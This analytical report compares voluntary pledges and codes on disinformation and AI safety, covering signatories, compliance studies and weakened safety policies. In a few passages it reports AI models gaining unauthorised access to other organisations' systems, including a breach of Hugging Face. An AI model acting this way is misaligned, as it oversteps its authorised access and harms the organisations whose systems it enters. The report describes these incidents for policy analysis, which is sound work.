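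Cost alone can't explain the timing of the cutbacks, since the measures also cost money in 2022. Some were also cheap. LinkedIn's fact-checking partner reviewed only 106 pieces of content in the second half of 2024. In June 2025 Google retired a feature that displayed fact-checks in search results, although fact-checkers supplied the material for free and, by Google's count, the feature produced over 120 million views in the EU every six months. Cost is a more convincing explanation for Commitment 27, which would have required the platforms to pay for a new institution.

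Cost and legal weight may be parts of one explanation. A company that ignores a promise faces few consequences as long as nobody checks. Once an auditor does, the company has to pay for compliance, accept a negative finding or withdraw the promise. This would mean that the January 2025 cuts mainly removed commitments that companies were not keeping. EFCSN, for example, says YouTube had never taken any real steps towards its fact-checking commitments. If this was true of companies in general, those that complied least should have cut the most.

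### How well the platforms had kept their promises

The broadest review is *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), from the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network. It assessed eight commitments on users, researchers and fact-checkers, using the platforms' reports for January to June 2024. For each service, two reviewers rated how complete and verifiable the report was. Of the 32 ratings, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low.

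The table sets these ratings beside the cuts made by the same seven services.

| Company (services) | Ratings on eight commitments | Cut in measures, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Bing, LinkedIn) | 8 low | 53% |
| TikTok | 2 high, 6 partial | 37% |
| Google (Search, YouTube) | 2 high, 4 partial, 2 low | 23% |
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | 6 partial, 2 low | 15% |

Microsoft fits the explanation well, since it had the lowest ratings and made the deepest cuts. TikTok doesn't fit it, because it had no low ratings but still cut over a third of its measures. More than half of the measures it cut concerned political advertising, though, and without them its cut would be 20%. Google fits it least, because it dropped the two commitments on which it had received high ratings, which were cooperating with fact-checkers and using their work.

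Reviewers disagree about Google, though. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) rated it only partial on the same two commitments, using reports from 2024 and early 2025. EFCSN is more critical, saying that YouTube used to report agreements with "EU-based fact-checking organisations" that worked in countries such as Myanmar, Brazil and Indonesia. If EFCSN is right, the high ratings reflect detailed reporting more than actual cooperation.

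TikTok's results also suggest that a platform can report well without behaving well. Botan and Meyer surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries about their experience of the platforms. TikTok's reports had the best ratings, but the experts called its support for fact-checkers very poor and its support for researchers poor. Meta's report on data access was only partly adequate, yet the experts rated its support for researchers excellent.

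Botan's later paper focuses on a February 2025 survey of 41 fact-checkers from 21 EU countries. They assessed 50 agreements with platforms. They generally rated their experience with Meta and Google as good or fair, with Microsoft as fair or poor, and with TikTok as poor. Their most common complaint was that platforms would not tell them what happened after a fact-check, such as whether it reduced a post's audience. One respondent praised Meta's programme but said that its yearly contracts made it hard to keep a team together.

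The sample is too small to compare the platforms reliably. Facebook and Instagram account for 36 of the 50 agreements, while TikTok and Bing have four each and YouTube has two. Many fact-checkers also depend on money from the platforms, which gives them a reason to want more commitments and perhaps a reason to soften their criticism of their largest customer. Botan concludes that cooperation is mostly performative, but the evidence supports this much better for Microsoft than for Meta.

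EFCSN's review of the reports for the second half of 2024 contains the most concrete figures. Facebook said it had used 150,000 fact-checking articles to label more than 27 million pieces of content in the EU, and that users abandoned 47% of attempted shares after seeing a warning. Both figures are self-reported, and the second has no comparison group, so it's unclear how many of those shares users would have abandoned anyway. Still, they describe a large programme. LinkedIn reported 106 reviewed items, down from 252 in its first report. Microsoft, which had once cited a single agreement with the news agency AFP 41 times, named no fact-checking partner for Bing in its new report.

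In a report filed after they withdrew, Google and YouTube wrote "not subscribed" under the fact-checking commitments, even though the report covered months when they were still signatories. They therefore never reported under the code whether they had kept those commitments in their last half-year as signatories.

In the US Climate Challenge programme, the utilities that joined late achieved the least. Under the EU code, Google and Microsoft were among the companies with the weakest records on fact-checking, though Google had signed in 2018 and Microsoft in 2019. Even an early signature is therefore not reliable evidence of good conduct.

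### Since the code became part of the Act

The first reports under the code's new legal status appeared on disinfocode.eu in March 2026 and cover July to December 2025. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok each filed one. No large platform has left the code since X did, although those that remain now face an annual audit of the commitments they have retained. The reviews by Botan, by Botan and Meyer, and by EFCSN all use reports from before July 2025, so they can't show whether the audits have improved compliance.

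Meta offers some early evidence because it runs the same services under different laws. It has dismantled its fact-checking programme in the United States. By September 2026 it was testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers there, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). The newsletter also cites an analysis by the publication Indicator, which found that such notes reached 3% of flagged posts on Instagram and 20.5% on X.

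In the EU, Meta's partnerships with fact-checkers were still running in September 2025, when EFCSN published its review. In July 2026 Botan wrote that platforms keep such arrangements in Europe because they have to. The code's legal weight may thus have led platforms to promise less but keep more of what they still promised. Meta's example alone isn't enough to establish the second effect, because the Act would require it to reduce the risks of disinformation even if it left the code. Meta may be keeping its European fact-checkers more because of the law than because it signed the code.

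## AI safety pledges without legal force

The disinformation code began as a pledge and later became part of a law. AI developers have signed at least seven pledges since 2023, none of which has legal force. In most of them, the developers promised a government that they would test their models, secure them or report on their risks.

| Date | Pledge and convener | Signatories | Main promises | Check |
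|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to July 2024 | White House voluntary commitments (Biden administration) | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. July 2024: Apple | Test models for dangerous abilities, share information on risks, secure model weights, reward people who report flaws, label AI output, publish reports | No outside check |
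| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul summit (UK and South Korea) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu. Later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 that defines intolerable risks, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them | Anyone can see whether a framework exists |
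| September 2024 | White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse | For AI training: Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft, OpenAI | Source training data responsibly and guard it against such images | No penalty |
| September 2024 | EU AI Pact (European Commission) | More than 100 companies at launch, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta | Plan for the AI Act, identify systems likely to count as high-risk, train staff | Companies report on themselves |
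| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments (Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China) | 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu | Safety teams, testing, data security, transparency | Left to the industry |
| February 2026 | New Delhi commitments, AI Impact Summit (Indian government) | Large international developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam | Share aggregated data on how people use AI, test models in more languages | No penalty |
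| 29 September 2026 | White House accord (Trump administration) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | An auditor for each company, no penalty |

Conveners usually publish who signed but not whom they asked, so the panel is the most convenient denominator for signing rates. Twelve of its 15 developers signed at Seoul, including all ten based outside China, while only six signed the 2026 accord. The Seoul pledge was more demanding, because signatories promised not to build some models at all, whereas the accord concerns only how a company supervises the models it builds. The difference in uptake probably has more to do with who was invited than with what the pledges required. Britain and South Korea sought companies from several continents, whereas President Trump invited American executives to a lunch.

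The 2023 commitments were narrower than they sound. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the July version covered only models more powerful overall than any model released by then, including GPT-4. A signatory whose next model only matched GPT-4 had no obligations for that model. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under both versions, the companies intended to keep their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

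The Seoul pledges covered the conditions under which a company would stop, while the New Delhi pledges covered usage data and tests in more languages. The economic models predicted that a weaker threat of regulation would make pledges vaguer before it reduced the number of signatures. The threat weakened between the two summits because Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. But India also had its own priorities as host, and a summit concerned with access to AI in poorer countries might have produced the same text under any American president.

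### The White House accord of September 2026

The text of the accord takes up one page, and a second page holds the signatures. Its title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

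1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
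4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord has no penalties or timeline, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), so a company that hasn't hired an auditor after a year has not missed a deadline. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement.

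Signing required the companies to do little that was new. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. The 2023 commitments, for example, included testing by outsiders. Two parts of the pledge are most likely to change something at a company that lacks them. An audit of the company's controls goes further than a test of one model, and a board committee that hears directly from the auditor could make it harder for executives to ignore a warning.

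The promise about hacking addressed recent incidents that had embarrassed AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own during testing. Another incident would now also look like a broken promise. Signing probably adds little risk, though, because a company can be sued over such an incident whether or not it signed. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action under a California law on unauthorised computer access, over its models' breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

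#### Who drafted it, and who did not sign

Evidence of Mark Zuckerberg's part in the accord now comes from several people, not just one unnamed source. According to Stan, two more people confirmed Semafor's account, and Politico's five sources described him as the chief architect. The idea came from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to him at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang then helped gather support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

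Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, both attended the lunch. Their attendance gave the companies an opportunity to sign, but it does not prove that anyone asked them to or that they refused. Bezos stepped down as chief executive in 2021, so he may not have come to make commitments for Amazon. The accord's subject does not explain why the two companies did not sign, since both train their own models and Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, signed.

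Uptake was 75% among the eight panel members with a senior figure known to have been at the lunch, 60% among the ten based outside China, and 40% across the whole panel. The first figure is the most informative about willingness to sign, but one of the lunch guests had written the text.

### Whether the threat of a law explains the timing

In early September 2026 a federal AI law looked closer than it had for some time. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a change many developers would welcome. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan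 moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill.

The chance of quick action then faded. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. By 16 September, the window for passing a law before the 3 November midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On the morning of the lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

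That day Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, also asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a bill that would reportedly have made safety reviews mandatory. He used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the midterms. The shared date is weak evidence that the accord stopped the bill, since bills brought up this way usually pass only if they are uncontroversial, and one objection was enough to block this one without an accord. The objection also does not show how a majority would have voted.

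The dates are evidence against the simplest version of the threat explanation, in which companies sign to stop a law that is about to pass. Zuckerberg and Johnson spoke in the week before the lunch, when a law was already very unlikely to pass before the election.

The threat is more plausible over a longer period. Three days after the lunch, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described an industry preparing for a Congress under Democratic control. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). A company expecting tougher scrutiny in 2027 could reasonably want a record of having acted. Johnson's involvement also fits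 this reading, since the Speaker has a large say in which bills reach a vote in the House.

But even a Democratic Congress would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Hours before the accord, he had promised that he would never "stifle the growth" of the technology. Firms therefore had little reason to expect a burdensome federal law in the next two years, whoever won in November.

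The companies also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to any law. They needed the president's goodwill, as well as permits and electricity for data centres, which had become unpopular with voters of both parties. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025. Anthropic's calls for a slowdown had made it a target of Trump's supporters, so a refusal to sign would have been conspicuous. Trump needed something to show voters before the midterms.

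The signatories did not agree on what the accord was for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called it only "a start", with David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who treated it as a finished job. Zuckerberg also called it a start. A developer that wants regulation and one that hopes to avoid it can both sign, because the text mentions possible later laws without calling for any.

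Firms probably signed partly because they worried about regulation in the years after the election. Even a weak threat could have been enough, because a small gain of any kind justifies signing a pledge that mostly restates what the signatories already do. In Segerson and Miceli's model of bargaining under threat, a weak threat can likewise produce an agreement if the terms are lenient, and in this case the firms wrote the terms themselves.

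### How sixteen companies kept the 2023 commitments

The best evidence on whether developers keep such pledges comes from a study of the first one, the eight White House commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the text. For example, they split the commitment on securing model weights into indicators for cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. They used an AI search tool to help search each company's publications up to the end of 2024, and gave the company one point for each indicator with sufficient evidence.

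Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Scorers who guessed at random would agree about half the time, so the commitments left a lot of room for interpretation. The team blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as "advancing privacy", where it's hard to say what the commitment requires.

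| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Amazon | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | Meta | 67% |
| Google | 77% | IBM | 53% |
| Microsoft | 73% | Nvidia | 50% |

These are the eight panel members among the signatories. Apple had the lowest score, 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The mean for all sixteen companies was 53.3%, or 16 of the 30 indicators, according to the results section of the published paper. The mean is given as 54% in the paper's abstract and 52% in the abstract on the journal's website.

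Security of model weights had the lowest average score, 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators. The paper's results section also gives an average of 22.9% for this commitment, which can't be right. If only five companies scored above zero and none scored above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21%.

#### Silence counted as failure

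A company scored zero on an item when the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it had kept its promise, so a zero does not show that the company broke it. The researchers chose this rule partly because outsiders can't inspect the companies, and partly because it treats all companies alike and lets each improve its score by publishing more. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required publication. A company that kept every promise but published adequate evidence for only 16 of the 30 items would score 53%, the same as the average.

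The rule lowers scores most for security, where a company has a good reason to keep quiet about how it protects its weights. It also favours companies with staff whose job is to write safety reports. Some of the eleven zeros are also odd because companies such as Palantir and Scale AI mostly don't develop models and may have few weights of their own to guard. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future pledges give different companies different tasks.

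Other scoring choices also raised the scores. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and most of those got the points automatically. All sixteen got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. The team also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got its point on protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

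A company can get credit for meeting a commitment even when it does so poorly. Transformer's July 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought that most companies technically met most commitments but often did so weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid people to report flaws, as promised, but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The article also cites a report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week and planned the launch party before knowing the results.

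The 53% is better read as the share of promises for which the public can find some evidence than as a measure of actual compliance, which could be higher or lower. The study's firmest finding is that citizens can verify little.

#### Early signatories and industry leaders

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. The later group had only two months less to comply, so time explains little of the gap. The US Climate Challenge programme had a similar gap, with utilities that joined at the launch performing better than those that joined later. But six of the seven early AI signatories made up the entire membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and these six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, closer to the later group's average. Being a large frontier developer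 with a public safety programme seems to matter more than signing early.

The study can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of non-signatories. Every signatory reported its models' capabilities, for example, which companies would do anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied the indicator on sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the AI Safety Institute test their models. That is a more demanding step and better evidence of effort, though it doesn't prove that the pledge led to the agreements.

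### The frameworks promised at Seoul

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments required each company to publish a safety framework by a known date. When the governments announced them in May 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had such a framework, and Google had published its own four days earlier. By the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them among the twenty Seoul signatories. The nine newcomers included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

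Most of the nine companies published their documents within weeks of the February 2025 deadline, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the pledge had no effect. This is some of the clearest evidence that a pledge without legal force can change what companies do. However, the only change was that companies published a document, and each company chose its own thresholds. xAI published a draft for the deadline and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took about six.

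Companies that had published frameworks didn't always report promptly on particular models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. The 2023 commitments called for reports on significant new models but left unclear whether that included experimental models in public use. Members of the British parliament later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises with this release.

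### Promises that developers weakened

Developers have also changed their own safety policies, including the frameworks that Seoul asked for. Comparing successive versions of these documents reveals several retreats:

| Company | Earlier promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023: devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to controlling superhuman AI, over four years | May 2024: dissolved the team responsible |
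| Google | 2018: no AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: removed the list of excluded uses from its AI principles |
| OpenAI | December 2023: fixed safety conditions for deploying and developing risky models | April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities | February 2026: dropped the promise to pause on its own |

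The later documents usually put something in place of what they removed. OpenAI attached conditions to its new clause. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In its new policy, Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on risk and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Even if that argument is right, the original promise may have been worth less than it appeared in 2023.

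Anthropic's change is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised not to develop a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. No one was responsible for deciding whether the change broke that promise. A company that sets its own thresholds can also revise them, so it may be able to change course without formally breaking the promise.

Competition appears in the explanations given for three of the four changes. This fits Gan's model of an AI race, because a company that promises to slow down loses ground to its rivals, while a promise to write reports doesn't put it behind. Developers have generally kept or extended their reporting promises but made their promises of restraint conditional on what others do. The 2025 and 2026 changes also followed the arrival of an administration opposed to regulation, which fits the prediction that companies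 weaken their pledges when the threat of regulation recedes. But Chinese developers were catching up in the same period, and there are too few cases to separate the effect of competition from that of the reduced threat of regulation.

Developers still hold models back sometimes. The day before the White House lunch, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The accord can't have been the reason, because nobody had signed it yet. But on the day of the lunch, as Basu relates, the New York Times revealed that months before OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers, the company's leaders had disregarded safety concerns raised internally. A company's public promises seem to be a poor guide to whether it will act on safety concerns.

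### Cheap signals or drafts of later law

Critics say these pledges reveal little about a company, because careless companies can make them as easily as careful ones. Grant Fergusson of the digital rights group EPIC told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. Such pledges may even do harm if they persuade legislators that a problem is being dealt with. Sacks, a government adviser, drew that conclusion from the accord. The experiments on private regulation described earlier found that modest voluntary programmes can weaken support for stricter rules.

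Supporters answer that pledges are quick and let governments see a policy working before they write it into law. An Amazon executive, Shannon Kellogg, called the 2023 commitments a foundation for the company's work with policymakers around the world. As a signatory, Amazon had reason to praise them, but later events partly support its view. Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic invented the format in 2023, and the Seoul commitments spread it to nine more companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The safety chapter of the EU's GPAI Code also calls for one.

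Government testing spread in a similar way. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. They did so under a president who had rescinded his predecessor's AI order, so the practice continued after the politics that produced it had changed.

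The laws may not have depended on the pledges. Legislators tend to require what leading companies already do, because it is easier to defend as feasible, and Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before any government asked for them. The pledge may have mattered mainly because it led the other companies to adopt the same practice, which left fewer with a reason to oppose a law requiring it.

The law also made only some of the promises binding. California's act requires each company to have a framework but lets it decide most of the contents, and a company that weakens its framework must publish the new version with its reasons, so restraint is still voluntary, as it was at Seoul. The accord's outside audits are the most likely of its four layers to become law next, because they are specific enough to copy. But that would happen only if signatories hired auditors, and the accord set no deadline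 for doing so.

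## The two EU codes tied to the AI Act

Microsoft has no duties under the White House accord, which it did not sign, but the AI Act still binds Meta, which refused to sign the GPAI Code. One might therefore expect both of the EU's AI codes to attract most of the firms that the Act covers. The AI content code had 266 signatories in November 2026. The GPAI Code, which is a year older, had 21 in September, plus xAI for one chapter. The gap is mainly because more organisations could sign the content code. The GPAI Code has slightly more signatories among the largest developers.

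### What GPAI Code signatories promise and what they get

Independent experts wrote the code's three chapters, and the Commission published them on 10 July 2025. Under the transparency chapter, a developer fills in a standard form for each model, with details such as its size, how it was trained, the kinds of data used and the energy consumed in training. The developer keeps the form up to date, shares the relevant parts with companies that build products on the model, and gives the AI Office more information on request.

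Under the copyright chapter, a developer adopts a copyright policy and accepts limits on its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. The crawlers must not get around paywalls, must skip websites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. The developer also takes steps to stop its models from reproducing protected works and names a contact for complaints. A publisher can check some of these promises against its own server records, so this chapter probably exposes developers to more risk than the transparency chapter does.

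The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk under the Act. They each write a safety framework, much like those promised at the Seoul summit, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They must consider four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. They also protect the model's weights from theft, send the AI Office a report on each new model, and report serious incidents. Developers that had published frameworks after Seoul had already done some of this work, but they had not been reporting to a regulator that could fine them.

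Signatories get simpler proof of compliance and a first year of presumed good faith. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must also take into account the commitments a company made under a code when it sets a fine. This benefit could matter more from now on, though the Act doesn't state how much the commitments should count.

Signatories also have a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the members when it first met at the end of January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). The group discusses guidance, technical developments and research. Its members can argue about what a vague commitment means before the AI Office settles on an interpretation. A large developer may value this more than the saved paperwork.

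Lawyers disagreed about how much pressure this puts on firms to sign. When the code came out, the Irish law firm William Fry wrote that companies that did not sign faced "immediate legal risk", and questioned whether the code was really voluntary. The American firm Paul, Weiss stressed that the code creates no binding obligations and only gives guidance on existing ones. The American firm's description has been more accurate, since not signing brought no risk of a fine in the first year.

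### The GPAI Code's list since August 2025

The Commission asked developers with models already on the market to sign before 1 August 2025. On that day it announced 26 signatories, as Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, reported. Dated copies of the European Commission's list show how it changed afterwards:

| Date of list | Full signatories | New names | Missing names |
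|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | | |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA | None |
| August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| September 2026 | 21 | None | None |

xAI appears on all four lists for the safety and security chapter alone. The table treats re-inventa as an original signatory, because a copy of the first list at ciplawyer.cn (2025) has the name Re-AuditIA in the same place, which was probably the same firm.

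Eight of the original 26 signatories (31%) had therefore left within about a year. The Commission's page gives no reason. They disappeared between April and August 2026, just as the AI Office was about to gain the power to fine, which suggests that some may have left to avoid fines. But developers of large models had far more to lose from a fine, and none of them left.

A more likely explanation is that the eight should not have been on the list. Only providers of general-purpose models can sign the code, and none of the eight is well known for developing one. The AI Office may have checked the list before enforcement began, or the firms may have realised the duties did not apply to them. If so, the original total of 26 overstated uptake. This explanation isn't certain either, because a few other little-known firms, such as Open Hippo and Dweve, stayed on the list.

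The departures did not affect the panel of 15 developers. Seven of them had signed the whole code by 1 August 2025, and all seven were still signatories in September 2026. None of the others joined in those 13 months, even though the AI Office gained the power to fine them in that period. This fits the prediction that firms are slow to leave a code tied to a law that still binds them. It also suggests that the approach of enforcement did little to persuade developers that had already refused.

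### The AI content code and its 266 signatories

The AI content code covers a narrower set of duties, in Article 50 of the Act. Companies that provide generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks in the output so that software can detect it. "Deployers", the organisations that use such systems, must tell people when an image, video or recording is a deepfake. They must also label AI-generated text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. A business that does not sign the code may use other methods, but it should be able to document how they comply with the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

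These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). National authorities are responsible for much of the enforcement against deployers, and many countries were behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. Signatories can use the code to show compliance whichever authority supervises them, which helps companies that operate in several countries.

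The first list of signatories had more than 180 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The number rose 40%, from about 190 at the end of July to 266 by 18 November. About half of the July signatories were small and recent companies (European Commission, 2026).

By November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. These add up to 322, so 56 of the 266 organisations must have signed both:

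| Sections signed | Signatories | Share of all 266 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers only | 47 | 18% |
| Deployers only | 163 | 61% |
| Both | 56 | 21% |

The total somewhat overstates the number of separate decisions to sign. Seven entries are local McCann advertising agencies in south-eastern Europe, and another seven are branches of the media agency Universal Media in the same region. A single manager may well have decided for several of them. Some entries appear to be individuals, and others are public bodies, including the European Court of Auditors and the provincial council of Barcelona. Some signatories of the providers' section are not subject to the Act's duty to mark output, because companies that only sell marking or detection tools may also sign that section.

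The Commission planned two taskforces for this code, to start in September 2026. Their members are to share good practice and report on how the measures work. The taskforces have 266 potential members, so a single firm will probably have less influence there than OpenAI or Google has in the GPAI Code's taskforce.

### Why one list is so much longer than the other

Almost 13 times as many organisations have signed the AI content code as have signed the full GPAI Code. Four possible reasons are the number of eligible organisations, the cost of complying, the copyright terms and the deadline for signing. The signatory lists provide good evidence about eligibility and the deadline, but not much about cost and copyright.

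Of the AI content code's signatories, 163 signed only as deployers. Most of them presumably don't develop general-purpose models, so they couldn't have signed the GPAI Code. Without the 163, the AI content code has 103 signatories. Many of those also build products on other companies' models.

Comparing firms that could have signed both codes is more informative. Six of the panel's 15 developers (40%) signed the AI content code: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Seven (47%) signed the GPAI Code in full, or eight (53%) counting xAI. Only 11 of the GPAI Code's 21 full signatories also signed the AI content code, and Amazon and IBM are among the ten that did not. If firms generally found the AI content code easier to accept, we would expect most of these ten to have signed it too. Some may still sign, since the code is newer.

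The number of firms that could have signed the GPAI Code is harder to determine. In August 2026 the Commission sent copyright questions to more than 30 AI companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Many of the questions concerned a summary of training data that only developers of general-purpose models have to publish, so the Commission apparently regards these companies as such developers. If so, at least 31 firms were eligible, and at most 68% (21 of 31) signed in full. If none of the companies questioned had signed, at least 52 firms would have been eligible, and the rate would be at most about 40%.

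The short deadline can't explain why so few developers signed the GPAI Code. They had only three weeks to read it and sign before 1 August 2025, but the code stayed open after that, and only three more signed in the next 13 months. The AI content code had a similar deadline for inclusion in its first list, which the European Commission moved from 22 to 27 July 2026. About 75 more organisations joined that code between the end of July and mid-November.

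A deadline may still lead firms to sign earlier. Of the 29 firms that have appeared on the GPAI Code's lists, 26 (90%) signed by the date the Commission had set. About 71% of the AI content code's November signatories had joined by the end of July.

**Copyright terms.** Only the GPAI Code has commitments on copyright. Meta is the only panel member that refused that code and signed the other, and one case isn't enough to tell whether copyright was the reason. In July 2025 the Commission announced that developers could opt out of parts of the GPAI Code, according to MLex. A developer that objected only to the copyright chapter could therefore have signed the other two, but none did, and xAI declined the transparency chapter as well as the copyright one. So objections to copyright alone are unlikely to explain most refusals, unless developers feared that a partial signature would draw attention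 to what they had left out.

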